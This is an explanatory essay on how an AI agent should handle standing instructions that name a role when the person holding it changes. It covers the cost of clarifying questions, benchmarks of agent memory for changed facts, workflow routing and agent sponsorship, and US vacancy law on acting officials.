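The other reply is that an agent can tell the manager about each inference, so that the manager has a chance to correct the first one before the agent builds a second on it. Kent can't reach Georgia during his errand, so going to Store Y is reasonable. But he also makes the later changes on his own, over several months when they could exchange letters. The objection is still a good reason to prefer instructions that state their purpose, since the agent then has less to guess.

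### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the manager avoids most of these difficulties, but if the agent asks constantly, having it forward the reports saves the manager little work. Whether to ask depends on how unsure the agent is and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Suppose the manager meant the role. Sending a report to Ana then costs 40, because Ben doesn't find out what is in it. If the manager meant Ana, sending it to Ben costs 100, because it tells him something private. A question costs 3 in the manager's time. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Let p be the probability that the manager meant the role. The average costs are then:

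- 100 × (1 − p) for sending the report to Ben
- 40 × p for sending it to Ana
- 3 for asking, if the manager answers promptly and correctly

When p is 0.9, the expected loss is 10 for sending the report to Ben, 36 for sending it to Ana, and 3 for asking. The agent should ask, even though it is 90 percent sure of the answer. If it couldn't ask, it should send the report to Ben.

Asking is better than writing to Ana when 3 is less than 40p, or when p is above 0.075. It is better than writing to Ben when 3 is less than 100(1 − p), or when p is below 0.97. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.075 and 0.97. Because wrongly writing to Ben is the worse mistake, the agent must be 97 percent sure before it writes to him without asking, compared with 92.5 percent to continue writing to Ana.

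More generally, let a be the harm from wrongly writing to Ana, b the harm from wrongly writing to Ben and c the harm from asking a question. Asking is best when c/a < p < 1 − c/b. This range widens as a or b increases and narrows as c increases.

| Change to the example | Ask when p is between | What to do at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 and 0.97 | Ask |
| A question costs 12 | 0.30 and 0.88 | Send to Ben |
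| A question costs 30 | Never | Send to Ben |
| Wrongly writing to Ben costs 20 | 0.075 and 0.85 | Send to Ben |
| Wrongly writing to Ben costs 1,000 | 0.075 and 0.997 | Ask |
| Any mistake would affect four reports | 0.019 and 0.9925 | Ask |

The range disappears once the loss from asking exceeds about 28.6. That is the average loss from writing to either person when p is about 0.71, where the agent has least reason to prefer one over the other, so asking is never worthwhile above that figure. The last row is the usual situation for a standing instruction. The agent asks once, but a mistake is repeated every week until somebody notices it, so an agent should be more willing to ask about a standing instruction than about a single email.

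The calculation assumes that the manager's answer is right. If one answer in five were wrong and the agent followed every answer, the expected loss from asking would be 12.2 (3 for the question itself and 9.2 for the resulting mistakes), which is more than the expected loss from writing to Ben without asking. A badly worded question such as "Did you mean Ana?" could easily produce wrong answers that often.

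In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) build a general version of this calculation into an agent. For each question it might ask, the agent lists the possible replies, estimates how likely each is, and works out how much better its best action would be after hearing the reply. It then subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the user the best question if the result is above zero. In the example above, the question about the reports is worth 10 before the penalty and 7 after it.

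Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. They compared it with agents that never asked questions, always asked a fixed number, stopped when they judged themselves ready, or asked until their confidence passed a set threshold. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It is appealing largely because it accounts for the stakes, which a fixed confidence threshold does not. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the same degree of doubt could justify more questions in diagnosis.

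But as in the imagined conversation, the language model itself supplies the user's likely replies, and here it also supplies the probabilities. If it wrongly treats managers as always meaning the role, it will be too confident about Ben and will underestimate the value of asking.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It compared a rule based on the value of information with a budget that limits how often an agent can interrupt its user, using three GPT models in four domains and 1,146 sessions for each setting of the rule. At equal expected burden on the user, agents with the budget earned 3.0 to 4.2 more points of reward than agents with the rule. However, the rule measured only how far a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. For the reports, that gain is at most 0.1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 100 or a million, so the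 result is weak evidence about rules that weigh the stakes.

The budget does address the combined burden of many questions, which the calculation for a single report leaves out. After a reorganisation, an agent may have thirty instructions that mention someone who has moved, and answering thirty separate questions would take the manager far more effort than going through one list with a few suggested answers.

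The agent can also act and say what it has assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes this response to an unclear request from asking about it and from failing to notice that it is unclear. An agent might write to the manager, "Ben leads the team now, so I sent him this week's report." The manager only has to reply if that was wrong, and a mistake then affects only one report. This may be the best choice for routine reports, but it isn't for private ones, because Ben will already have read the first one.

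### Whether language models notice and ask

A language model may recognise that a request is unclear and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) first had models judge whether a question was ambiguous, then put the same question to them directly to see whether they would ask for clarification or say they needed more information. The models could recognise ambiguity but rarely asked about it.

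The experiments also gave some of the models retrieved background text. This made their answers considerably more accurate, but it made the models less likely to ask for clarification, on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Similarly, an agent with a staff directory can look up "team lead", find Ben, and have what seems to be a complete answer, although the directory can't show whether the manager wanted whoever is team lead or Ana in particular.

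An agent can also act correctly without noticing that an instruction is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examined five cases in which an instruction contained a verb, such as "finalize", that could mean quite different operations. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. When things went well, the model had happened to choose the less risky meaning, which *AgentAbstain* calls "safety-by-luck". An agent that looks up the current team lead each time gets the weekly reports right by the same kind of luck, but in May it sends Ben a birthday card meant for the previous lead.

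A developer also can't fix this just by making a model more inclined to ask. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead in one case where it should have stopped, and asked for needless clarification in another. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

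Training appears to help. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when a question is valuable, tested them on both vague and fully specified instructions. The trained agent asked a question on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions, and it chose correctly whether to ask on 83.95 percent of all instructions. Other methods that asked questions about as often differed substantially in how often they chose correctly, so the number of questions is a poor measure of judgment. Even the best method chose wrongly on about one instruction in six.

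These tests use requests that are unclear when the user makes them, whereas "Forward reports to the team lead" was clear in January. The difference may matter because a vague request often has a visible gap, such as a flight booking without a date, while nothing in the manager's sentence looks incomplete after the handover. *AM-Bench* (2026) is better suited to telling the two problems apart because it gives each task in a complete version and in six others, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either missing or ambiguous. It also varies the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools, and finds that the same change to that software can help one model and harm another. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will ask sensible questions just because the same model did so in a different product.

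Other recent benchmarks measure how much asking a question helps. In *LHAW* (2026), agents work on long tasks with details removed and can consult a simulated user who has the full request. The test varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be and records the improvement per question. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses planning problems for which a program can calculate exactly how much worse the plan would be without a particular fact. As a control, it includes facts that make no difference to the plan. A handover often produces such facts. For example, if the agent learns that Ana has moved to another desk but still leads the team, it has no reason to ask anyone about the move.

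Models may be better than people at asking what a phrase refers to. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared the two on instructions for placing blocks and found that people rarely asked directly about an ambiguous phrase. When an instruction mentioned "the previous one", which could have meant either of two things, a model described both and asked which was right. A human assistant might not ask what "the team lead" means for fear of looking foolish, but an agent doesn't have that reason to stay silent.

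The wording of the agent's question still matters. Li and colleagues reward a model for a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. By that measure, "Did you mean Ana?" would score almost nothing, because the manager would say yes on either reading. The agent would score far higher by asking, "Ben has taken over from Ana. Should he get the weekly reports from now on, or should they still go to her?", because the reply depends on what the manager wants.

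## How does an agent find out that a role has changed hands?

An agent can ask whether Ben should get the reports only if it knows that he has taken over from Ana. The manager, who already knows about the change, may not think to tell the agent, and Ben may not know that the agent exists. The agent therefore usually depends on a role record, which is the directory, register, rota or message it uses to learn who holds a role. Even a correct record doesn't help if the agent checks it at the wrong time.

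### When the agent looks

Suppose the manager gives the instruction on 5 January, Ben takes over as team lead on 6 July, and a report arrives on 13 July. The agent could look up the team lead once, when it saves the instruction, or it could check on a schedule or each time a report arrives.

| When the agent looks | Last lookup before it sends the report | Person found | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
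| Once, when it saves the instruction | 5 January | Ana | Ana |
| On the first of every month | 1 July | Ana | Ana |
| When each report arrives | 13 July | Ben | Ben |

The agent that checks monthly will correct itself on 1 August, but the one that checked only in January will keep writing to Ana until somebody intervenes.

The table assumes that the directory changed on the day Ben took over, but often it will change later. If the directory changes L days after the appointment and the agent looks every T days, the agent's information stays wrong for L + T/2 days on average. With a three-day lag and a monthly lookup, that is about 18 days, or 2.6 misdirected weekly reports per handover. A daily lookup reduces the figure to 0.5, and a lookup for every report reduces it to 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show that once the agent looks daily, only a faster update to the directory would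 make much difference.

A role can also change hands after the agent looks up the holder but before it sends the report. On 6 July the agent finds Ana in the directory at 8:59 and starts writing a cover note. The directory changes to Ben at 9:00, and the agent sends the report to Ana at 9:01. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents that run unattended, recommends checking just before an action that the recipients are still the ones a person approved. If they have changed, the agent should stop and prepare a new request. Here, the agent would repeat the lookup after writing the note. A tiny gap remains because ordinary email can't make delivery conditional on a directory entry, but a report that reaches Ana a second after the handover will rarely do any harm.

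Approvals need more care because they take longer. The agent might ask Ana for permission to spend at 8:59, get her answer at 9:30 and pay the supplier at noon. Checking the directory before asking wouldn't reveal that Ana had stopped being team lead by the time she said yes. The sample approval in the slides covers one exact action, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Before paying, the agent could also check that the approver still leads the team. That would rule out Ana's late approval, but it would also cancel one she gave properly at 8:50, so the manager has to decide whether approvals should stay valid after a handover.

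To follow some instructions, an agent needs to know who held a role in the past. The instruction about the Harris complaint refers to whoever was team lead when it was given. If the first message about the complaint doesn't arrive until August and the agent looks up the team lead only then, it will find Ben. Under the lapsing reading, if Ana is team lead in both January and December, the agent needs to know whether Ben held the job in between. A directory that lists only current holders doesn't show that, or who led the team during the month a report covers.

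### How offices already route work

Companies used software to route tasks between employees long before they had AI agents, and its designers had to decide when the software should choose the person for each task. *Workflow Resource Patterns*, by Russell, ter Hofstede and colleagues, catalogues the methods available in commercial workflow systems. Four of these methods closely match instructions discussed earlier.

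| Method | Example from the catalogue | When the system settles on a person | Similar instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct allocation | Only Fred may fix the Bentley | When someone designs the process | The birthday card for Ana |
| Role-based allocation | A manager approves a travel request | When the task is ready to start | Reports for whoever leads the team |
| Case handling | One legal adviser prepares a whole defence | When the case, or its first task, needs someone | The Harris complaint |
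| Retain familiar | The umpire of a match also writes the match report | When the later task needs someone | Figures for whoever led the team that month |

Russell and colleagues describe direct allocation as a "static binding" of the work to one person. They recommend it for tasks that only that person can do well, but note that it leaves the system little freedom to share out work. All the commercial systems they examined offered role-based allocation in some form. The distinction has lasted, and TIBCO's *Workflow Resource Patterns Support* lists both methods among those its product supports.

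Another method, deferred allocation, reads the recipient from a data field when the task runs, so changing the field redirects all future work. But the field may name a person, a group or a role, and the system has to distinguish between these. The name may also match nobody. An AI agent's saved note is similarly ambiguous if it contains only "Recipient: Ana", because it doesn't show whether the manager chose Ana or a lookup returned her name.

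Role-based allocation doesn't determine what happens to a task that is already on Ana's list when Ben takes over. One of the systems, COSA, handled this by keeping the rules on who receives a task separate from the rules on who may carry it out. A person who received a task without being authorised to do it could pass it to someone else but not complete it. If a spending request were still on Ana's list on 6 July, she could forward it to Ben but not approve it.

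When an agent writes to a role mailbox, the receiving organisation works out who currently holds the role. Many companies have addresses that begin with "sales", "support" or "security". *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) set out this convention as an internet standard. An organisation that offers a service on the paper's list must support the matching mailbox and deliver its mail to "a recipient appropriate for the referenced service or role". An agent that writes to a team-lead address can therefore use the same address for years while the company changes who reads it.

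Sending weekly reports to a role address is often the simplest solution, but the agent can't see who receives them. If nobody redirects the mailbox in July, Ana will go on reading Ben's reports. If someone closes it because nobody knows what it is for, the reports may reach no one, as happened with Brevo's renewal notices. Crocker suggests sending an automatic acknowledgement, though this proves only that the mailbox works. A role address is also wrong for anything meant for Ana personally.

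Role-based access control applies the same idea to permissions. An administrator gives a role access to the salary file and then gives the role to Ana. When Ben replaces her, the administrator moves the role to him, and nobody has to edit the permissions on the file. The system normally checks a person's roles when that person signs in or tries to open something. If Ana is still signed in when the role moves, she may be able to open the file until her session expires.

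Access control also checks only whether Ben holds a given role, whereas an agent forwarding a report needs to know who holds it. If five people share a "manager" role, all five can open the file, but the agent can't tell from the role which of them should approve a purchase.

On-call rotas are better suited to finding a person because they assign each period to someone in advance. If Ana is on call until 9:00 on Monday and Ben takes over then, an alert at 8:58 goes to Ana and one at 9:02 goes to Ben. There is no lag unless people swap shifts without changing the rota. An alert that Ana hasn't answered by 9:00 still needs a rule, since a reminder could go to either of them. Few companies plan changes of team lead so precisely, but a directory could at least record the date Ben's appointment takes effect.

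### When the person responsible for an agent leaves

Microsoft has an explicit succession rule for one role connected with AI agents. Microsoft Entra, a directory and sign-in service for organisations, can give an agent its own account, called an agent identity. Each account needs at least one sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs the agent. Microsoft lists team leads among the typical sponsors, so Ana might well sponsor the agent that forwards her reports.

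According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, if a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra ID "automatically reassigns sponsorship to the sponsor's manager". If Ana leaves the company, her manager becomes the sponsor, even if Ben has her old job. The rule gives the agent to someone who can be expected to know about Ana's work and who can then hand the agent to Ben, so sponsorship follows neither the role nor its occupant.

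As worded, the rule doesn't cover Ana's move to another department, since she hasn't left the organisation. An administrator can handle moves with a lifecycle workflow, an automated procedure that runs when an employee changes jobs or leaves. Microsoft lists three sponsorship tasks for these workflows. One emails the sponsor's manager about the change, another emails any other sponsors, and the third is "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager".

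The third task is hard to reconcile with the automatic rule, because a workflow for people who leave shouldn't need to request a transfer that happens anyway. Microsoft may intend the task mainly for people who move. But it mentions only the two email tasks in its administrators' guide, which also contains the automatic rule. A company that relies on the third task or the automatic rule should test it with a spare account.

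The emails matter even when the transfer is automatic. Microsoft warns in its implementation guidance that without lifecycle workflows, a departing sponsor's agents pass to the manager without notice. The directory then correctly lists a new sponsor who doesn't know about the job, and the agent keeps all its permissions.

A company can come closer to role-tracking by making a group the sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) restricts which kinds of group qualify but allows dynamic membership groups, which add and remove people according to a rule. If the rule selects people by job title, Ben joins when his title changes. He may not be able to act immediately, though, because the check on a sponsor's authority can take up to 24 hours to succeed after such a change, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage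 owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

None of these arrangements changes who receives the reports. Entra can record that Ben is responsible for the agent while the agent's saved instruction still contains Ana's address.

### How a saved memory turns a role into a person

An agent can lose track of the role in an instruction without deciding that the manager meant Ana personally. On 5 January it reads "Forward reports to the team lead", finds Ana listed as team lead in the directory, and sends her a report. At the end of the session it writes "Weekly reports go to Ana" in a summary for later use. The summary is accurate but omits that Ana receives the reports because she is the team lead. In July the agent may correctly conclude from an announcement that Ben now leads the team, yet not connect this with the reports.

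Once the agent's notes record Ana's name in place of her role, it will keep following Ana even if someone else takes over the role. A better model for interpreting descriptions won't help, because the description is gone. Asking the manager whether the reports should still go to Ana may correct the mistake, but the agent no longer has a reason to ask.

A memory system can also make the opposite mistake. If it replaces "Ana leads the team" with "Ben leads the team", it has the right answer for the weekly report but loses the answer for the Harris complaint. *PACMI* (2026), a design for agent memory, tries to avoid this by keeping old facts and marking them as superseded. It also records which memories depend on which others, so when a fact changes, the system can follow those links to find what else may be out of date. "Weekly reports go to Ana" would depend on "Ana leads the team", so Ben's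 appointment would lead the agent back to the instruction. However, PACMI starts with a graph in which these links are already marked, so an agent that never recorded why Ana gets the reports would have no link to follow.

A saved instruction should therefore keep what the manager wrote separate from what the agent found. It could look like this:

| Field | Saved on 5 January | Added on 13 July |
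|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Forward reports to the team lead" | Unchanged |
| Given by | Ana's manager, 5 January | Unchanged |
| Reading | Follows the role (inferred, not confirmed) | Unchanged |
| Person found | Ana, staff number 1182 | Ben, staff number 2047 |
| Source | Staff directory, entry for team lead | Staff directory, entry for team lead |
| Date of lookup | 5 January | 13 July |
| In the role since | Not shown | 6 July |

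The agent adds the July entries without deleting the January ones. The staff number is safer than an email address, which may change if Ana marries or pass to somebody else after she leaves. Recording the source lets the agent repeat the lookup in the same place and lets a person trace a wrong answer. It doesn't prove that the role record is genuine, since someone may have forged or altered it.

A summary can keep the essentials in about 90 characters, as in "Reports go to the team lead (Ana on 5 January, per staff directory; check before sending)."

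### Whether agents notice that a fact has changed

Researchers have tested agents' memory for changing facts since at least 2024, when the benchmark LongMemEval included a set of "knowledge update" questions. In these, a user mentions a fact in one conversation and changes it in a later one, and the model has to answer with the new value. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) gave all 78 questions to models that either could see every relevant conversation or had to answer only from 300 characters of notes, which they rewrote after each conversation.

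GPT-5.4 scored 92 percent with the conversations in view and 77 percent with only its notes. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82 to 63 percent. Patel then tested GPT-4.1-mini on longer versions of 25 questions, with about 48 conversations each instead of two, and its score with notes fell from 68 to 28 percent. With 24 times as much space for notes, it still scored 28 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more space doesn't help much if the model writes down the wrong things.

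Some of the errors had little to do with changing facts. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. This is ordinary forgetting, so the drop from 92 to 77 percent probably overstates how often models confuse an old fact with a new one. Forgetting can be just as harmful for a standing instruction, because an agent that has lost the announcement about Ben will keep using Ana's address.

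Plainly worded updates were much easier. Frontier models scored 100 percent on Patel's artificial histories, which stayed in view and stated each change in a form like "X now Y". An agent that can still see the message "Ben now leads the team" should therefore have no trouble saying who leads it. Agents begin to have difficulty when the message is indirect or when they have to find it in memory.

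*STALE*, the 2026 benchmark of unannounced changes described earlier, shows what can go wrong at the second of these steps. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems with GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem scored better than the same model without a memory system (17.8 versus 8.7 percent). When the researchers asked LightMem directly whether an old fact still held, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5 percent of cases but ranked the old evidence first in 88.2 percent. The problem had started when LightMem saved the new information. It often found the old memory then, but classified only 3.3 percent of the old memories it found as needing an update.

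Chao and colleagues' own memory system marks a fact's current value as unknown when new evidence shows that the old value no longer holds but doesn't establish what replaced it. In a handover, this would let an agent that reads Ana's farewell message stop treating her as team lead before it learns about Ben.

A model's general knowledge can distort these tests. MemoryAgentBench, which tests among other things whether agents discard outdated facts, sometimes plants a false fact in the agent's memory and scores the agent on using it. *CMI-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a question about which language Theodor Herzl speaks. The planted answer is French, but a model may disregard it and answer German from its own knowledge, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the memory system failed. Tests about a company's team lead avoid this problem if the company is fictional.

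*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is the closest existing test to looking up who holds a role. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, including who chaired an organisation, coached a team or headed a government. The agent receives statements in date order and then must give the current value. Its memory contains both the old and the new statement, and both mention the name in the question, so an ordinary search has little basis for ranking the new one first. On the 468 facts reserved for the final test, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53 percent of the time.

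Putting the newest statement first placed the current one at the top in 92.5 percent of cases, but the old statement was usually still on the list. The important result is the answer a language model gives after reading the whole list, which Murshed measured for two models, with and without the year beside each statement.

| What the memory gave the model | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, years shown |
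|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar statements | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| The same statements, newer one first | 32.9% | 95.7% | 67.7% | 94.4% |
| Current statement first, old ones kept | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Current statement first, old ones overwritten | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Both methods put exactly the same statement first for every question, so the large gaps when years aren't shown must come from the old statements further down. Showing the year nearly removes the gaps. This strongly supports keeping a date with every lookup, because the date lets an agent keep the history without being misled by it, provided the dates are right.

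An agent can also miss a change when people shorten the role's or team's name. One method linked statements about the same thing by matching the full name, and it found the current value 97.2 percent of the time. When every later statement used a short form of the name, its score fell to 16.9 percent. People in offices use short forms constantly. The directory may list "Customer Operations, Northern Region" while everyone writes "the Northern team", and an agent that doesn't connect the two won't learn that the team has a new lead.

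Murshed also tested products that developers already use, on a smaller set of 150 facts. Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid when it saved the new ones, but its default search did not use the marks. It ranked the current fact first in 34.7 percent of cases by default and in 83.3 percent when the search used the marks. In one version of Mem0, 62 percent of saved memories carried a source label that belonged to a different person or organisation, so a source field is useful only if someone has checked that the software fills it in correctly.

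All these benchmarks test whether an agent knows the current fact or acts on it. StaleBench explicitly asks for the current value and leaves out cases where it is unclear whether a new statement replaces an old one. An agent that always used the latest team lead, whatever the instruction was for, could therefore get full marks. None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell an instruction that follows the role from one that follows the person who held it. A study that does may exist, perhaps under another name, but these memory scores don't measure that ability.

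### A test with paired instructions

A direct test would use pairs of instructions that are identical except for their purpose. For example:

- "Send the weekly report to the team lead, who uses it to plan the next week's work."
- "Send the weekly report to the team lead, who is using it for an evening-class dissertation."

In the first session, the agent receives one of the two instructions, and the directory lists Ana as team lead. Over the next few sessions, it sends reports and does unrelated work. Then Ben replaces Ana, who moves to another department but keeps her email address so that a failed delivery can't reveal the change. In a later session, another report arrives with no reminder of the handover, and the test records who the agent sends it to. The planning report should go to Ben and the dissertation report to Ana.

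The agent should get credit only if it handles both instructions in a pair correctly. If each instruction counted separately, an agent that always wrote to Ben would score 50 percent without considering the purpose. Under paired scoring, that agent would score zero, and one that chose at random would score 25 percent.

| Agent | Planning report | Dissertation report | Pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
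| Uses the purpose and knows about Ben | Ben | Ana | Yes |
| Always follows the role | Ben | Ben | No |
| Always follows the person | Ana | Ana | No |
| Uses the purpose but missed the handover | Ana | Ana | No |

The last two agents behave identically. The researchers could tell them apart by running each pair again with the current directory entry beside the new report. The agent that had missed the handover should now send the planning report to Ben, while the one that always follows the person still won't.

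Memory should be tested separately, by preserving the manager's exact words in some runs and leaving only the agent's summary in others. If the agent gets the pairs right with the original wording but wrong with the summary, it can interpret the instruction but doesn't save enough of it.

A version with no stated purpose would show which reading the agent uses by default. Another version, in which Ben joins the team but Ana remains its lead, would catch agents that switch to any new name they see. Asking the manager instead of sending the report should count as a separate result, since it is neither a correct delivery nor a wrong one.

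Before testing any agent, the researchers should show the instructions to people who do this kind of work and keep only the pairs on which those people largely agree. Some may think that even the dissertation report should stop when Ana changes jobs, because she no longer has a reason to see the team's business. With 200 pairs, a score of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that uses the instruction's purpose from one that guesses, but not to rank two good agents with close scores.

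## What should happen when the role is vacant, shared, temporarily filled or abolished?

Every version of that test has exactly one team lead on any given day, but real teams can go weeks without a lead, have two at once, or disappear in a reorganisation. A role-tracking agent needs lead(t), the team lead at time t, to be a single person, but it is nobody during a vacancy, two people when the job is shared, and meaningless after the company closes the team. These problems don't affect the birthday card, which goes to Ana whatever happens to her old job.

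### When nobody holds the role

Suppose Ana leaves on Friday 12 June and Ben doesn't start until Monday 6 July. Three weekly reports arrive in between. The agent can hold them for the new lead, send them to a deputy, escalate them to the team lead's supervisor, or ask the manager who gave the instruction what to do.

Holding the reports keeps them private and gives Ben a full set on his first day, but nobody acts on them for up to three weeks. A deputy probably knows the work best, though the manager may never have wanted a deputy to see the team's salaries. The team lead's supervisor has the authority to deal with almost anything but may know little about the details. The manager who wrote the instruction can explain what it was for, if they answer in time.

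The choice depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do and whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

| | Delay does little harm | Delay does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Hold it, or use the deputy and tell the manager | Use the deputy at once and tell the manager |
| Hard to undo | Hold it and ask the manager | Escalate, and meanwhile do only what someone can reverse |

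A weekly planning report can wait, but a security warning can't. At Equifax, intruders found the unpatched website two days after the public warning. Sending the warning to the deputy does almost no harm, even if somebody else turns out to be responsible. Deleting old customer files is hard to undo and rarely urgent, so the agent should hold a request to do it. If a supplier wants a non-refundable deposit by Thursday, the agent should take the matter to the team lead's supervisor and ask the supplier for more time.

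The agent should treat sending the manager's travel plans to the deputy as hard to undo, because nobody can make the deputy forget them. Sharing private information is easy to misclassify as reversible because an email takes only a second to send.

US federal law combines several of these options. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 covers most federal agency posts that require Senate approval. *The Vacancies Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, explains that when an official dies, resigns or can't do the job, the "first assistant", usually the top deputy, automatically becomes the acting official. The President can instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a sufficiently senior employee of the same agency. If nobody is validly acting, the duties reserved for that office pass to the agency head. If the agency head's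 own post is vacant, there may be nobody who can perform its reserved duties.

This default works only when it is clear who the deputy is. The National Park Service had several deputy directors, and a federal court held that none of them automatically took over the director's duties. A team with two deputies has the same problem unless somebody has named one of them as the stand-in.

A person acting as deputy doesn't automatically take over when the role above falls vacant. In August 2019 the Director of National Intelligence and the principal deputy left on the same day. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Designating an Acting Director of National Intelligence* (2019) that an acting principal deputy couldn't become acting director by virtue of that job. On this view, someone working down a list of successors should skip any post whose holder is only acting. The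 same rule suits an agent. If Carla is Ana's deputy and a colleague is covering for Carla's holiday, that colleague shouldn't receive Ana's spending requests. Otherwise, authority over the team's money could pass to someone nobody had chosen for either job.

### When the deputy arrives after the vacancy

American appeals courts have recently had to decide whether someone can be made deputy to an empty office and then run it. Jason Frierson resigned as US Attorney for Nevada, the top federal prosecutor there, on 17 January 2025, and his first assistant, Sue Fahami, took over automatically. In April the Attorney General gave the job to Sigal Chattah under a different law, which allows such appointments for 120 days. Chattah resigned two days before her time ran out. The Attorney General then appointed Chattah as first assistant, on the theory that this made her the acting US Attorney.

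Miller (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Jackson*, held that only a first assistant who was in place when the vacancy arose automatically takes over the role. The Third Circuit had already reached that conclusion in a New Jersey case, in an opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The Second Circuit (2026) ruled against the government in a similar case from New York.

The executive branch had taken the opposite view since 2001. Its lawyers relied on the Act's wording, which refers to the first assistant "to the office" and not to the officer who left, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues have asked the Supreme Court to consider the question on the government's behalf. The courts' rule also creates a practical problem, because new administrations often fill important posts through first assistants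 they have just named, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Failed US Attorney Push to Haunt Future Administrations*.

Whichever reading of the Act prevails, the courts' rule makes sense for an agent. Carla is a reasonable default recipient because someone picked her to work under Ana before the role became vacant. Anyone who makes Carla deputy during the vacancy is in effect choosing the next team lead, so the agent should check whether they are the appointing authority, meaning the person or body entitled to decide who holds the role.

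The government also argued that Chattah could exercise all of a US Attorney's powers because the Attorney General had delegated them to her. Miller held that the Act prohibits delegating all of a vacant office's powers to one person. An agent could produce the same result by accident. If it sends Carla every report, spending request and access request because she answers quickly, she will soon be running the team though no one appointed her. The agent should tell the manager about the first few it sends her, so that the manager can either appoint her or spread the work.

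### When someone fills the role temporarily

Where a statute authorises someone to perform a role without being its permanent holder, American courts have usually given that person the same authority as the absent official. The Congressional Research Service notes a possible exception, in which a court held that an acting Secretary of Homeland Security couldn't change the department's order of succession. That limit is sensible, because an acting official needs nearly all of a job's powers to do it but doesn't need the power to decide who does it next.

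Under the Vacancies Act, acting service can generally last 210 days. The limit applies to the vacancy as a whole, so if one official acts for 150 days, the next has 60 left. Acting service can continue while the Senate considers a nominee, and for another 210 days if the Senate rejects or returns the nomination. For vacancies around the start of a new presidency, the initial limit is effectively 300 days. If someone performs one of the office's exclusive duties without complying with the Act, the action has no legal force and the agency can't ratify it later.

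The word "acting" doesn't show how long someone may hold a role. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2022) compares two acting heads of the same agency. Nancy Berryhill served under the Vacancies Act and exceeded its time limit. The President designated Kilolo Kijakazi under the Social Security Act, which sets no limit, so she could stay until he chose another acting head or the Senate confirmed a permanent one. Similarly, an agent that finds only "Carla, acting team lead" in a directory also needs to know who appointed her and when her time in the role ends.

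The Supreme Court of the Philippines considered a longer temporary arrangement in 1990. In April 1986 the Minister of Tourism designated Ramon Binamira general manager of the Philippine Tourism Authority. Binamira took office the same day and served for almost four years. He said that government offices, including the President's, had acknowledged him as general manager. In January 1990 President Corazon Aquino declared the designation invalid because the law required the President to fill the post. She gave the job temporarily to the new tourism secretary, Peter Garrucho, and Binamira sued to get it back.

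Cruz (1990), in *Ramon P. Binamira v. Peter D. Garrucho, Jr*, distinguished appointment from designation. In an appointment, the authority with the power to fill an office selects someone to hold it, while a designation only adds duties to those an official already has. People also use "designation" loosely for a temporary appointment, in which case the appointing authority can replace the person at will. Binamira lost because the minister had no power to choose him, and even a valid designation would have given him no right to stay.

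A role-tracking agent would have been right to send Binamira the authority's weekly reports in those years, because he was doing the work, but it shouldn't have assumed he would serve the general manager's full six-year term, until 1992. Most offices don't distinguish "appoint" from "designate" this carefully, so an agent shouldn't read much into either word in an announcement. The sender's authority and whether the announcement gives an end date are better evidence.

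This suggests different treatment for different instructions.

| What the instruction provides | Should it reach the acting occupant? |
|---|---|
| Notices, reports and warnings | Yes, in full |
| Requests to approve routine spending | Yes, if the acting occupant has the power to approve |
| Access to files | Yes, with an end date |
| Requests to approve a long commitment, such as a five-year contract | Only after checking with the manager |
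| Information that depends on personal trust | No, unless the manager agrees |

An acting lead who receives only part of the information may do the job badly, so the default should be full access for a limited time. If Carla fills in from 12 June to 6 July, she may well need the salary file, but if the agent grants open-ended access, she will still be able to read it in August. A time limit on Carla's authority doesn't shorten a long contract she signs, though, and Ben will have to work under it.

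Sometimes the permanent holder keeps the title while somebody else does the job. When the Director of National Intelligence left in 2019, Joseph Maguire, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, took over as acting director. He still held his old office, but a statute barred him from performing its duties while he served elsewhere. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that another person could act for him at the Center. A report addressed to "the Director of the National Counterterrorism Center" should then have gone to that person, although a search by title would have found Maguire.

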